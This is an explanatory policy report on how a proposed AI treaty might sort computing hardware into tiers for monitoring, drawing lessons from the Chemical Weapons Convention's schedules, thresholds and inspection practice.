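# Sorting AI computing hardware into treaty tiers by danger and by commercial use

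## What would an AI treaty sort into tiers, and why sort at all?

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), the international treaty that bans chemical weapons, places the chemicals of most concern on three lists called schedules. A chemical's schedule determines how much its makers must report and how readily international inspectors may visit them. The treaty assigns a chemical to a schedule based on how close it is to a weapon and how large its lawful trade is. Researchers who propose a treaty on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) face a similar task in sorting computing hardware.

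### Chips, clusters and operations

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called parameters. Developers set them through training, in which a computer processes enormous quantities of text, images or other data and adjusts the parameters a little at a time to improve the model's predictions. Running the finished model for users, such as when a chatbot works out its next word or a service translates text, is called inference.

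Both activities consist mainly of multiplying and adding large tables of numbers, and computers can do most of that work in parallel. AI accelerators are chips built for it. The best known is Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022. Faster chips now exist, but people still measure computing power in "H100-equivalents", each the amount that one H100 supplies. Engineers wire hundreds or thousands of accelerators into a cluster so that they can share a single job, and they house clusters in data centres, buildings with large power supplies and cooling. "AI compute", or just "compute", means the chips together with the calculation they perform.

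The unit of calculation is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one sum or multiplication on decimal numbers. FLOP per second gives the speed of a chip, and total FLOP gives the size of a training run:

total FLOP = number of chips × FLOP per second per chip × seconds × share of rated speed achieved

An H100 is rated at about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at the number precision common in training. At that speed, a thousand of them perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about twelve days. Real clusters lose a good deal of time moving data, and at a third of the rated speed the same run takes about five weeks.

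The same accelerators can do training and inference. One training run needs far more compute than one answer to one user, but there are many users, and Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) judged in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that most AI compute was already going to inference. An inspector cannot learn from a chip count whether the chips are being used for training or inference, or how they will be used next month.

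### Why compute is the thing to check

A government will hesitate to restrain its own AI industry if it cannot tell whether its rivals are doing the same. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that even rival powers have cooperated when facing extreme shared dangers, but that one-sided restraint could leave the restrained party behind. So a treaty needs something that outsiders can check, and most candidates are poor.

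AI models are hard to sort into treaty tiers. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief *Verification of Frontier AI*, techniques for looking inside a model cannot yet reliably prove its properties to another party. Data and algorithms are hard to restrict because anyone who obtains them can copy them at almost no cost. Sastry and colleagues note that the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s. Researchers' talent is hard to measure, and civil liberties rightly limit how far a state may track people.

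That leaves chips, which can be in only one place at a time and can be unplugged by whoever holds them. Two developers cannot use the same capacity at once. Inspectors can count chips, and each type has a measurable speed, memory and connection bandwidth. Large clusters are also hard to overlook. Sastry and colleagues calculate that 20,000 H100s would draw more than 25 megawatts (MW) before adding networking, storage or cooling. Developers of the most capable models need such clusters, since the compute used for notable models had doubled about every six months for more than a decade when Sastry and colleagues wrote.

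The strongest argument for regulating hardware may be that so few companies supply it. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study for the Existential Risk Observatory, describes the current bottlenecks. The Taiwanese firm TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the advanced packaging that leading accelerators need. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, builds the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at a handful of sites could therefore track new chips from the factory onward, which no one could realistically do with software.

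Chips that have already left the factory are harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten rely on counts by Epoch AI, a research group that collects statistics on AI. Epoch counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and could attribute 15.7 million to an owning company, but the large facilities it had identified held only 15% of the total. Some of that gap exists because Epoch looked only for large sites and used only public sources.

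Compute is also an imperfect stand-in for what a treaty would aim to control. Sastry and colleagues call training compute a high-level proxy for a model's capabilities. Better algorithms get more out of each FLOP, so a compute limit would have to fall over time to keep covering the same capabilities. Somebody may also find a modification that takes little compute and makes an existing model much more capable. Finding a data centre does not reveal what its owner runs in it.

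### What an agreement might limit

The simplest proposal is a ceiling on the size of training runs. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, models such an agreement among the NATO states and China, with a ceiling that rises in steps as the parties meet agreed conditions. Finke expects AI to keep improving under the ceiling through better data and algorithms.

Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would prohibit training outright above a set size, which ranges from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. By the arithmetic above, a thousand H100s could exceed the lowest ceiling within weeks. Reaching the highest would take 100,000 of them nearly four months at full rated speed, or most of a year at a third of that speed. A treaty with the lowest ceiling would therefore have to cover far smaller buildings than one with the highest.

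A treaty could use rules other than a ceiling. Baker and colleagues list rules that would require regular tests of frontier models for risks to international security, publication of each model's training compute, limits on models specialised for military use, or a halt to work on a model while its risks look unmanageable. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a lighter scheme, in which developers notify their government or an international body before a large training run, and firms that rent out compute confirm the notice before granting access. Small users would have no duties at first.

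Baker and colleagues find that checking compliance involves the same two jobs whichever rule the parties choose. Inspectors have to confirm that declared work is what the operator claims, and that there is no undeclared work, either at data centres they know about or at ones they do not. Baker and colleagues consider only "large-scale" compute use, meaning what thousands of high-end chips can do over several months. They count chips under one controller together even if the chips sit in many different places. Otherwise, an operator could stay under a limit by dividing a cluster among several sites.

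No treaty of this kind exists. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to open a channel for reporting incidents. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) classes these steps as confidence-building measures without verification or enforcement. It expresses doubt about going further because New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026, and because AI is a general-purpose technology, which makes cheating hard to detect and disclosure unattractive.

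On 20 November President Trump announced that he and President Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that there were no details of what these would be or when the two sides would negotiate them. The two leaders also reached an understanding that humans must stay involved in military decisions made with AI, but according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks includes it. For now, the design of tiers concerns only proposed treaties.

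### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The CWC opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997. Its 193 member states have agreed never to develop, make, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, and to destroy any they hold. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, runs the treaty. Member states meet there to decide policy, and a permanent staff receives their declarations and sends out inspectors.

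Civilian industry makes and uses many of the same substances as chemical weapons programmes. Phosgene, a lung-damaging gas that armies used in the First World War, is now a feedstock for plastics. Thiodiglycol goes into inks and dyes and is also a precursor of mustard gas. *The "Science for Diplomats" Annex on Chemicals* (2019), the OPCW's annotated edition of the schedules, lists both alongside the nerve agent sarin. If inspectors had visited only arsenals and army depots, a state could have hidden a weapons programme inside a commercial factory. The negotiators therefore had to bring private plants under the treaty, but they could hardly subject a plastics factory to the same checks as a nerve-agent laboratory. They sorted chemicals into schedules, which set only how much checking each chemical gets and do not define what counts as a chemical weapon.

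### Why sort at all

Suppose an AI inspectorate could make 300 site visits a year. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide that draw more than 0.1 MW, roughly the load of a hundred H100s. If inspectors visited all of these equally often, they would reach each one every 33 to 100 years. The same estimate puts 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, and inspectors who visited only those could reach each one roughly every one to four years. The estimate is probably an undercount, and it includes all kinds of data centres, most of them unconnected to advanced AI, but the proportions matter more here than the exact counts. An inspectorate that spreads its visits evenly would spend nearly all its effort on sites that could not break the rule, and would visit the others too seldom to deter anyone.

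More money would solve only part of this. Baker and colleagues point out that checking small-scale use would intrude on modest clusters and even consumer hardware, and would need more precise methods than checking large-scale use. Verification commonly relies on random samples and approximate measurements, so a small violation can fall within the margin of error.

Automatic checks might one day reduce the need for sorting, because an inspectorate could monitor every accelerator if each could securely report its own activity. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares how ready each checking method is with how much a treaty would depend on it. It finds that the methods best suited to a treaty mostly still need research or remain speculative, while those available today suit a treaty poorly. Experts cited by the UN Scientific Advisory Board disagree widely about the prospects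 for hardware that could verify compliance between states. Optimists expect it to take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while pessimists think it is impossible.

Inspecting only the biggest sites would leave room for cheating. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably identify a facility of about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draws about 10 MW and needs conspicuous cooling equipment. They acknowledge that this figure rests on a single piece of open research, and intelligence agencies may do better. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling equipment resembles what sits on the roof of a hospital or hotel, and at 100 the whole installation fits in a 12-metre container. Yet 1,000 H100s are enough to break the lowest of the proposed ceilings in a matter of weeks. If a treaty set that ceiling but put no duties on smaller sites, a cheat could exceed it at a site too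 small for satellites to identify reliably.

Koopmanschap and Barten would close this gap, in principle, by having no lower tier for any computing capacity large enough to violate the agreement. Their model regime puts every AI accelerator in a monitored facility. They set aside the legal and commercial friction this would cause, though, and similar friction pushed the CWC's drafters towards schedules.

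Between checking everyone equally and checking only a few, a treaty can have a lightly watched category whose members report what they have and receive an occasional or remote check. Deciding what belongs in it is difficult. The CWC's rule is easy to apply when a chemical's danger and its commercial use both point to the same level of control. Sarin is extremely dangerous and has almost no lawful use, so strict control costs industry almost nothing. Phosgene is harder to place because armies have killed with it and manufacturers need it in bulk. The negotiators put it on Schedule 3, the most lightly checked of the three lists.

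AI accelerators seem to pose the same problem as phosgene, but more acutely. The chips best suited to a forbidden training run are also the ones cloud companies buy in the largest numbers to run search, translation and chatbots for the public, and nearly all of that use is lawful. Their danger would put them in the strictest tier, but their commercial use would put them in the most lenient. A rule that weighs danger against commercial use may therefore be unable to sort chips by type, though it might still sort them by how many an operator gathers in one cluster or by what the operator does with them.

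## How does the Chemical Weapons Convention weigh danger against trade?

The negotiators chose phosgene's schedule using written guidelines, which open the OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals*. Each schedule has its own criteria, which member states must consider whenever somebody proposes to list a chemical. Most of the criteria concern danger, and one for each schedule concerns lawful use.

### Two scales in three lists

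When deciding whether a chemical belongs in Schedule 1, states consider whether anyone has developed, produced, stockpiled or used it as a chemical weapon. A chemical with no such history can still pose a "high risk" to the treaty if it closely resembles a listed agent, if it is toxic enough and has the other properties that a weapon needs, or if it can serve as a precursor (an ingredient that reacts to form another chemical) in the last stage of making a listed agent. States also consider whether the chemical has "little or no use" for permitted purposes.

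The criteria for Schedules 2 and 3 follow the same pattern but are worded less strongly. Each schedule has a part A for toxic chemicals and a part B for precursors. The table lists the criteria side by side.

| Criterion | Schedule 1 | Schedule 2 | Schedule 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk to the treaty | "high risk" | "significant risk" | "a risk" |
| Toxicity and other properties | "would" enable use as a weapon | "could" enable it | "might" enable it |
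| Past as a weapon | counts | not a criterion | counts |
| Role as a precursor | used in the final single technological stage of making a Schedule 1 agent | used in a final-stage reaction for, or important in making, a chemical on Schedule 1 or 2A | important in making a chemical on Schedule 1 or 2B |
| Lawful trade | "little or no use" | "not produced in large commercial quantities" | "may be produced in large commercial quantities" |

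From the Chemical Weapons Convention's strictest list to its most lenient, the criteria describe less danger and allow for more commercial use. A history as a weapon counts toward placement on both the strictest and the most lenient list, so it cannot by itself decide between them. For a proven war gas, the size of its lawful market mostly determines the list.

The guidelines give no formula for combining the criteria. States must take the criteria into account, but they can still keep a chemical off a schedule when it meets several of that schedule's criteria. The guidelines also set no tonnage for "large commercial quantities" and no lethal dose for "high risk".

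Negotiators would have struggled to agree on such numbers. In *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*, a guide written for the UN's disarmament research institute during the talks, Bernauer (1990) judged an agreed estimate of a significant quantity of chemical weapons "difficult if not impossible to produce". What counted as significant depended on each country's location, strategic situation and perceived threats, and governments also disagreed about how useful chemical weapons were in war.

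### Where real chemicals landed

Sarin fits every part of the Schedule 1 description. Armies stockpiled it, and Bernauer records that the Soviet Union included it when showing its chemical arsenal to foreign delegations at Shikhany in October 1987. Sarin has no industrial market to weigh against this military history.

Thiodiglycol, the ink and dye ingredient, is harder to classify. It is a precursor to mustard gas, which is on Schedule 1, and read literally, the Schedule 1 criterion for last-stage precursors might cover it too. But its lawful use counts against putting it on Schedule 1, and its market is too small for Schedule 3, so it is on Schedule 2.

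PFIB (perfluoroisobutene), a highly toxic gas that damages the lungs, is on Schedule 2 for a different reason. It is an unwanted by-product of making fluoropolymers, the family of plastics that includes non-stick coatings. Manufacturers do not sell it in bulk, so strict rules interfere with little trade, although they subject ordinary plastics plants to inspection.

Phosgene, another lung-damaging gas, has a record of use in war that PFIB lacks, yet it is on the more lenient list. Hydrogen cyanide, which armies used in the First World War, is on that list too. Industry makes both in bulk, and hydrogen cyanide goes into plastics and synthetic fibres. Phosgene would rank at least as high as PFIB if danger alone decided the ranking. This suggests that a large enough trade can outweigh a history of use as a weapon.

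German forces released chlorine at Ypres in 1915, and industry produces it in enormous quantities for water treatment, plastics and many other uses. It therefore meets two Schedule 3 criteria, past use as a weapon and large commercial production, but it appears on no schedule in the OPCW's annotated edition of the lists. It also falls outside the category that covers plants making unlisted organic chemicals, because it contains no carbon. The most likely reason for leaving it out is that chlorine is so common that declarations would give inspectors a great deal of paperwork and little useful information.

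The drafters also made finer adjustments within the schedules. Several entries cover whole families of related molecules, so that a chemist cannot escape a listing by changing a side chain. The drafters exempted fonofos, which farmers used as an insecticide, from one Schedule 2 family, and two amino alcohols with ordinary industrial uses from another. The annex gives no reasons, but each exemption frees a commercial product from a family that the drafters otherwise considered dangerous. They set much lower reporting and inspection thresholds for BZ, an incapacitating agent, than for other Schedule 2 chemicals because of the particular risk it poses.

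### Why chlorine can still be a chemical weapon

The lists determine only how closely a chemical is monitored. Whether someone may possess it depends on Article II. Under that article, toxic chemicals and their precursors are chemical weapons unless the holder intends them for a permitted purpose and their types and quantities fit that purpose. Specialists call this the general purpose criterion.

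A "toxic chemical" is any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes, whether or not it is on a schedule. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, research and medicine, protection against toxic chemicals, military uses that do not depend on toxicity, and law enforcement. Chlorine is therefore lawful in a waterworks but a chemical weapon when loaded into a bomb. Even some of the most dangerous agents are allowed in amounts that suit a permitted purpose. A laboratory may hold a little sarin to test gas masks but could not justify holding tonnes of it.

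A poisoning in England in 2018 showed how much depends on this rule. Novichoks are nerve agents the Soviet Union developed during the Cold War. On 4 March somebody used one in Salisbury to try to kill Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy and double agent. A second exposure followed in nearby Amesbury on 30 June, and the incident was fatal. According to the OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019), the organisation's analysis confirmed that the chemical was not on any schedule.

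Although this nerve agent was not on the treaty's lists, it was a chemical weapon under the general purpose criterion as soon as somebody made it to poison people. But routine industry declarations and inspections did not cover it, because they are based on the lists. A laboratory making small amounts of it had no duty to report them as Schedule 1 work, and a state sending it abroad had no Schedule 1 transfer to notify.

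States must also declare any chemical weapons they possess, listed or not, but a government with a secret programme will not comply. Another member state can ask for a challenge inspection, a visit at short notice to a site it suspects, but it must first have some reason to suspect that site. Inspectors cannot see a holder's intention, so they judge whether the type and amount of a chemical, and the equipment around it, fit the stated purpose. That judgement is straightforward for tonnes of a nerve agent and very hard for a tank of chlorine.

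In one place, the drafters did use a number to weigh danger against trade. Article II defines a chemical weapons production facility, which members must declare and destroy, as equipment used for the final stage of making either a Schedule 1 chemical or any other chemical that can serve as a weapon and has no permitted use above one tonne a year in the state concerned. A factory built to make Novichoks in quantity would have met this test long before those chemicals were listed.

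The same definition excludes a plant that makes such a chemical as an unavoidable by-product of lawful work, if the chemical makes up no more than 3% of total output and the plant is subject to declaration and inspection. Without that exception, a lawful plant could count as a weapons factory because of an impurity.

The Convention has a separate rule for riot control agents such as tear gas, because police forces around the world use them but negotiators feared that armies would develop them into a new kind of weapon. In the Conference on Disarmament's *Explanatory Note on the draft Chemical Weapons Convention* (1992), the chairman of the negotiating committee warned of a "grey area" in which nobody could tell "real" chemical weapons from "non-lethal" ones. The final text permits riot control agents for law enforcement but forbids them as a method of warfare. Members must declare which ones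 they hold. Some delegations had also wanted them to report toxicity data and types of munitions.

The Convention still prohibits using phosgene and chlorine as weapons, even though it treats phosgene leniently and leaves chlorine off its lists. In practice, though, the prohibition is harder to enforce for these chemicals because they get less routine checking. An AI agreement with a lightly checked tier would need a similar rule on how the hardware in that tier may be used.

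### How the negotiators struck the balance

The Conference on Disarmament, the body in Geneva where states negotiate arms treaties, and its predecessors had discussed a complete ban since 1961. For much of that time, governments disagreed about whether to admit foreign inspectors at all. The Soviet Union and its allies thought national controls and some limited international procedures would be enough, while Western states wanted inspections that a government could not refuse. In August 1987, as Bernauer recounts, Soviet foreign minister Eduard Shevardnadze accepted such inspections.

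Chemical companies had paid little attention until then. Bernauer attributes their late interest to the speed of the talks after 1986, which suddenly put a treaty within reach. On 12 October 1987 the board of the US Chemical Manufacturers Association, which represented about 90% of American chemical manufacturing, announced its conditional support. It wanted the US government to secure protection for confidential business information, and it opposed any expansion of the planned checks on civilian plants, arguing that no routine system could be foolproof. European and Japanese associations took similar positions, and in September 1989 the world's chemical industry jointly endorsed a treaty for the first time at a conference in Canberra.

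Bernauer calls supporting the treaty "a hard choice" for companies, since it would mean extra work and some risk that inspectors would take their secrets. Governments had good reason to involve companies, because they needed technical advice and Bernauer expected early consultation to remove possible opposition before national parliaments voted.

The dispute over secrets produced a separate annex on confidentiality. Under the 1989 draft, the inspectorate would sort what it learned into four classes, from publishable to most sensitive. A company could point out equipment or documents that had nothing to do with the inspection, and inspectors would have to use the least intrusive method that worked. Some delegations thought the problem was exaggerated and argued that inspectors should ask only for the information they needed.

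Governments also tried out inspections before they agreed to them. By the end of 1989, 18 states had submitted results from trial inspections on their own territory, mostly at plants that made or used Schedule 2 chemicals. They found it hard to define what an inspector should examine in a multi-purpose plant, which can switch from one product to another. They also found that checking a plant's records might reduce the need to take samples. Bernauer thought the trials also had a political use, since they could make intrusive checks more acceptable to governments and companies.

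Schedule 3 remained a weak point because the 1989 draft required states to report on these chemicals but provided for no routine inspections of the plants that made them. Australia proposed spot checks to test the reports. West Germany proposed letting the inspectorate make short-notice visits on its own initiative, and also suggested giving it the right to query the data states submitted. The last idea reportedly met resistance because it would have meant closer monitoring of Schedule 3 chemicals.

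By June 1992 the delegations had accepted the idea of three levels of checking for industry, covering Schedule 2, Schedule 3 and other chemical plants, with separate rules for the warfare agents on Schedule 1. They still disagreed about how much of industry to include. Some wanted a regime that was "deep and narrow", some wanted one that was "broad and shallow", and others wanted nothing beyond Schedule 3. The chairman's compromise draft allowed inspections at Schedule 3 plants, but it covered only producers, not companies that processed or consumed the chemicals, and it set the inspection thresholds towards the high end of the figures under discussion. It brought other organic chemical plants into a simple reporting system and put off inspecting them for several years.

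Companies therefore got high thresholds and strong protection for their secrets, but not the narrow system the American association had asked for in 1987. Neither Bernauer's account nor the chairman's note shows how far lobbying, rather than the governments' own caution, shaped any one provision.

The chairman also had to settle the lists, because years of talks had not produced full agreement on them. Some of his decisions had little to do with the written criteria. He removed botulinum toxin from Schedule 2, although several delegations wanted to keep it there because the separate treaty on biological weapons had no verification system. Most delegations felt that the two toxins already on Schedule 1, ricin and saxitoxin, were enough to show that the treaty covered toxins.

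Other placements resulted from bargaining. Some delegations wanted to delete six chemicals from Schedule 3. Two of the six were precursors of nitrogen mustards, blister agents related to mustard gas, and there was a case for moving these two up to Schedule 2 based on both their risk and the quantities produced. The chairman left them on Schedule 3 and deleted three other chemicals, which the drafters had already exempted from Schedule 2. These three were evidently fonofos and the two amino alcohols, since today's text also has three exemptions, and they ended up on no schedule.

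He added that delegations should judge this compromise together with his decision not to require declarations from companies that consume Schedule 3 chemicals. Which chemicals went on a list and how strict its rules were became part of the same bargain. A state that disliked a chemical's placement could accept it more easily if the list imposed fewer duties.

The treaty's preamble also states a desire "to promote free trade in chemicals". Delegations had argued over whether members could keep export restrictions against each other once the treaty was in force, and some insisted that every state had a sovereign right to control its exports. The chairman's draft barred members from restricting trade with each other in ways inconsistent with the treaty's object and purpose. In his view, controls unrelated to chemical weapons could continue.

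### How a chemical joins a list

Changing the body of the treaty is very difficult. Under *Article XV Amendments*, a third of the members must first support holding a special conference. A majority of all members must then vote for the amendment, with none against, and every state that voted for it must ratify it. According to the chairman's note, several governments had insisted on a veto.

Most delegations wanted to be able to change all the technical annexes without sending each change to national parliaments, because the rules were untested. Others worried about using this procedure for provisions that affected civil rights, such as the rules on access to private property. The compromise allows the faster procedure for every change to the chemical lists, but not for changes to the most sensitive rules on inspections and confidentiality.

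On the faster route, the OPCW's Director-General has 60 days to evaluate a proposal. The Executive Council, a smaller group of member states, has 90 days from receiving the proposal to make a recommendation. If the council recommends adoption and no member objects within another 90 days, the change is approved, and it takes effect 180 days after the Director-General notifies members. An unopposed change can therefore take about a year. If any member objects, the next annual conference of all members decides.

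The Novichok case was the first use of this procedure to update the lists. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of the agents on 16 October 2018, seven months after the Salisbury attack. The council recommended adoption on its deadline, 14 January 2019. A member state then objected. Kimball's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals* identifies it as Russia.

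Russia had meanwhile proposed its own additions. According to the OPCW's *Changes to Schedule 1 of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019), another objection stalled these too, and the four governments held talks between June and August 2019. In September, Russia submitted a modified proposal covering further nerve agents, including a group called carbamates. The annual conference adopted both proposals by consensus on 27 November, according to the OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General in Response to the Adoption of Two Decisions* (2019).

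The additions took effect on 7 June 2020, 27 months after the attack and almost 20 months after the first proposal. Without the objection, the Western proposal could have been in force by about October 2019, so the dispute delayed the update by roughly eight months. Kimball quotes the Director-General, Fernando Arias, who saw the decision as evidence of the treaty's "adaptability". But the lists had not changed since 1997, and states updated them only after an attempted assassination, so a less generous reading is also possible.

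Even then, information arrived slowly. The OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020) required members to notify transfers of the new agents from 7 June 2020 and to declare their plans for 2021 by 2 October 2020. Their first reports on past activity were due by 31 March 2021 and covered only the period since June 2020. National law could take longer to change. The changes came into force for Canada, one of the countries that had proposed them, on 5 February 2021, according to the Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling* (2021).

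The general purpose criterion limited the harm from this delay, since the agents were illegal throughout. The listing added routine oversight. Alastair Hay, a University of Leeds toxicologist who attended the conference, told reporters that the OPCW could now "keep tabs on these chemicals", according to The Wire.

Listing the Novichok agents took a year of diplomacy, even though they had no significant lawful market and so no industry had a reason to resist. A proposal to move a bulk chemical from Schedule 3 to Schedule 2 would bring manufacturers into the argument too. The 2019 decisions changed only Schedule 1, so the placements that depend most on the size of a trade were the same in 2020 as in 1997. Article XV does not move a chemical automatically when its market grows or shrinks. A member state has to propose the change, and any other can force a vote. That process is slow for a product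 whose market changes as quickly as the market for AI chips.

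## How much checking does each chemical tier get in practice?

The Verification Annex, an appendix to the Convention, sets out what the makers of each kind of chemical must report and when inspectors may visit them. Parts VI, VII and VIII cover Schedules 1, 2 and 3. Part IX covers "other chemical production facilities" (OCPFs), which make organic chemicals that are not on any schedule. A plant must report if its yearly quantity is above the declaration threshold, and the OPCW may routinely inspect it if the quantity is above the inspection threshold, which is usually higher. Companies send their figures to their own government, which passes them to the OPCW in The Hague.

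### The rules on paper

| | Schedule 1 | Schedule 2 | Schedule 3 | OCPFs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration threshold, per year | any amount at a state's main facility or for protective work; above 100 g elsewhere | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes in all, or 30 tonnes of one chemical containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine |
| Inspection threshold, per year | every declared facility | 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
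| Notice before inspectors arrive | not fixed in Part VI | 48 hours | 120 hours | 120 hours |
| Longest visit, unless both sides agree to extend it | not fixed in Part VI | 96 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Yearly limit on visits | none; frequency depends on risk | two per site | two per site, and a national cap shared with OCPFs | two per site, and a national cap shared with Schedule 3 |
| Trade | only between members, for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, with 30 days' notice | none with non-members | sales to non-members need an end-use certificate | no restriction |

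The three Schedule 2 thresholds apply to different chemicals. The lowest is for BZ, an incapacitating agent. The middle one is for the other toxic chemicals on the list, such as PFIB, and the highest is for precursors such as thiodiglycol. The thresholds apply to plants that produce, process or consume the chemical, whereas Schedule 3 plants report only production.

NACWC's *Thresholds*, a page from India's national authority for the Convention, describes inspection thresholds as generally ten times the declaration thresholds. The ratio is exactly ten for Schedule 2 and a little under seven for Schedule 3. Most OCPFs that make enough to report also make enough to be inspected. The exceptions are plants that report because of phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine, elements found in many nerve and blister agents. Those plants must report from 30 tonnes but get no routine inspections below 200 tonnes.

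An OCPF report gives the plant's name, location, main activities and a broad range for its output, but does not name each chemical, so inspectors may not learn exactly what a plant makes until they are inside it. Sites that produce only hydrocarbons or explosives do not report under Part IX, whatever their output, which exempts a large part of bulk industry.

The purpose of a visit also varies by tier. At a Schedule 2 plant, inspectors check the declared quantities, look for signs of diverted material, and confirm that the plant is not making chemicals from Schedule 1, the strictest tier. At Schedule 3 plants and OCPFs, they have a day to check that the plant's activities match its declaration and, above all, that it is not making Schedule 1 chemicals.

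### Products with a little of a listed chemical

Many ordinary goods contain scheduled chemicals. Manufacturers use dimethyl methylphosphonate, a Schedule 2 precursor of sarin, as a flame retardant in plastic foam. Triethanolamine, a Schedule 3 precursor of a nitrogen mustard, is used in shampoos and cosmetics. If the rules treated every mixture as the pure chemical, a foam factory would have to declare that it uses a nerve-agent precursor.

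The annex generally waives declarations for mixtures with a low concentration of a Schedule 2 or Schedule 3 chemical. The waiver doesn't apply if the chemical is easy to recover and there is enough of it to threaten the treaty's purpose. The drafters left the numerical limits to the members' annual conference. In 2000 the conference exempted mixtures containing 30% or less of a Schedule 3 chemical or a Schedule 2 precursor. Members didn't agree on a limit for the toxic chemicals in Schedule 2 until 2009. Mixtures with 1% or less of one of these are now exempt whatever their volume. Those with more than 1% and up to 10% are exempt only if the plant's yearly amount of the chemical stays below the inspection threshold.

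PFIB, a by-product of fluoropolymer manufacture, shows how the two limits work. Suppose a plant's process stream contains 5% PFIB. At 15 tonnes a year, the stream holds 750 kg, below the one-tonne inspection threshold, so the plant has nothing to declare. At 30 tonnes, it holds 1.5 tonnes and the plant must declare it. A 500-tonne stream at 0.5% would hold 2.5 tonnes but still be exempt, because the conference judged such a dilute mixture a poor source for a weapon.

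Separate trade exemptions let members sell goods containing a Schedule 2 chemical to non-members if the chemical makes up 1% or less of the goods for a toxic chemical, or 10% or less for a precursor. Members may also sell them consumer products that contain these chemicals and are packaged for retail sale.

The test of how easily someone could recover the chemical has a counterpart in computing. Phones and laptops contain processors that can do AI arithmetic, but a developer would find it very hard to use millions of them together in one training run.

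### How inspectors choose a plant

Schedule 1 and Schedule 2 sites above the inspection threshold receive an initial inspection. After that, the OPCW decides how often to return by weighing the danger of the chemical, the characteristics of the plant and the work done there.

A computer program picks Schedule 3 sites and OCPFs for inspection at random, with weights that make some sites more likely to be chosen. One weight is meant to spread inspections fairly across countries. Another reflects what the OPCW knows about each site, such as its equipment and activities. For OCPFs, the annex adds a third weight for proposals from member states, who were to agree later on how it would work.

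A site can also fall into more than one category, for example by making both phosgene and unlisted chemicals. Under a 2014 method, the program treats such a site as already inspected once inspectors have visited it under any category, which makes another visit less likely.

The annex also caps how many of these visits a country can receive in a year:

maximum visits = 3 + 5% of the country's declared Schedule 3 sites and OCPFs, or 20, whichever is lower

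A country with 20 such sites can receive at most four visits a year, enough to reach a fifth of them. With 100 sites, the maximum is eight. The ceiling of 20 visits takes effect at 340 sites, so a country with 1,000 sites can have at most 2% of them visited in a year.

The cap protects governments from excessive inspections, and it may have made the regime easier to accept. It also makes a plant in a country with a very large chemical industry less likely to be inspected than a similar plant in a country with a small one. Under an AI agreement that copied this formula, inspectors would check a smaller share of data centres in the countries that have the most, where a forbidden training run is also most likely.

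### How often inspectors come

The OPCW (2025) counted 5,502 declared industrial sites at the end of 2024, 5,072 of them above the inspection threshold. It made 200 industry visits that year and, according to its *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026), another 200 in 2025, in 39 countries. The odds below are visits divided by the number of inspectable sites at the end of 2024, and the average gap is the number of years between visits to a site if visits were spread evenly.

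| Tier | Declared sites | Inspectable sites | Visits in 2024 | Visits in 2025 | Chance of a visit per year | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 28 | 11 | 11 | 39% | 2.5 years |
| Schedule 2 | 457 | 229 | 42 | 49 | 18–21% | about 5 years |
| Schedule 3 | 400 | 374 | 10 | 10 | 2.7% | 37 years |
| OCPFs | 4,617 | 4,441 | 137 | 130 | 2.9–3.1% | 32–34 years |
| All | 5,502 | 5,072 | 200 | 200 | 3.9% | 25 years |

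Half of the Schedule 2 sites report but are not open to routine inspections. In the other tiers, nearly every site that reports can be inspected, so the odds of inspection are low because there are few inspectors, not because of the thresholds.

The OPCW made 241 industry visits every year from 2015 to 2019. The number fell to 82 in 2020 and 80 in 2021 because of the pandemic, then recovered to 160 in 2022 and 196 in 2023. The plan was 210 for 2026 and 241 for 2027. Even at 241 visits a year, the average site would wait about 21 years for a visit.

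Inspectors rarely find anything serious. In 2024 they recorded no "uncertainties" about whether a site was complying, but 11 visits raised issues that needed further attention. After 108 of the 200 visits, inspectors recommended that the declaration include more information. Three visits went to OCPFs that turned out not to be inspectable because of errors in their declarations. The lack of serious findings could mean that companies comply or that a one-day visit would miss a careful cheat, and these totals can't show which.

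Laboratory tests could help settle that, but inspectors seldom use them. Only six of the 200 visits in 2024 included sampling and analysis. Eleven visits did in 2015, and none did in 2021 or 2022.

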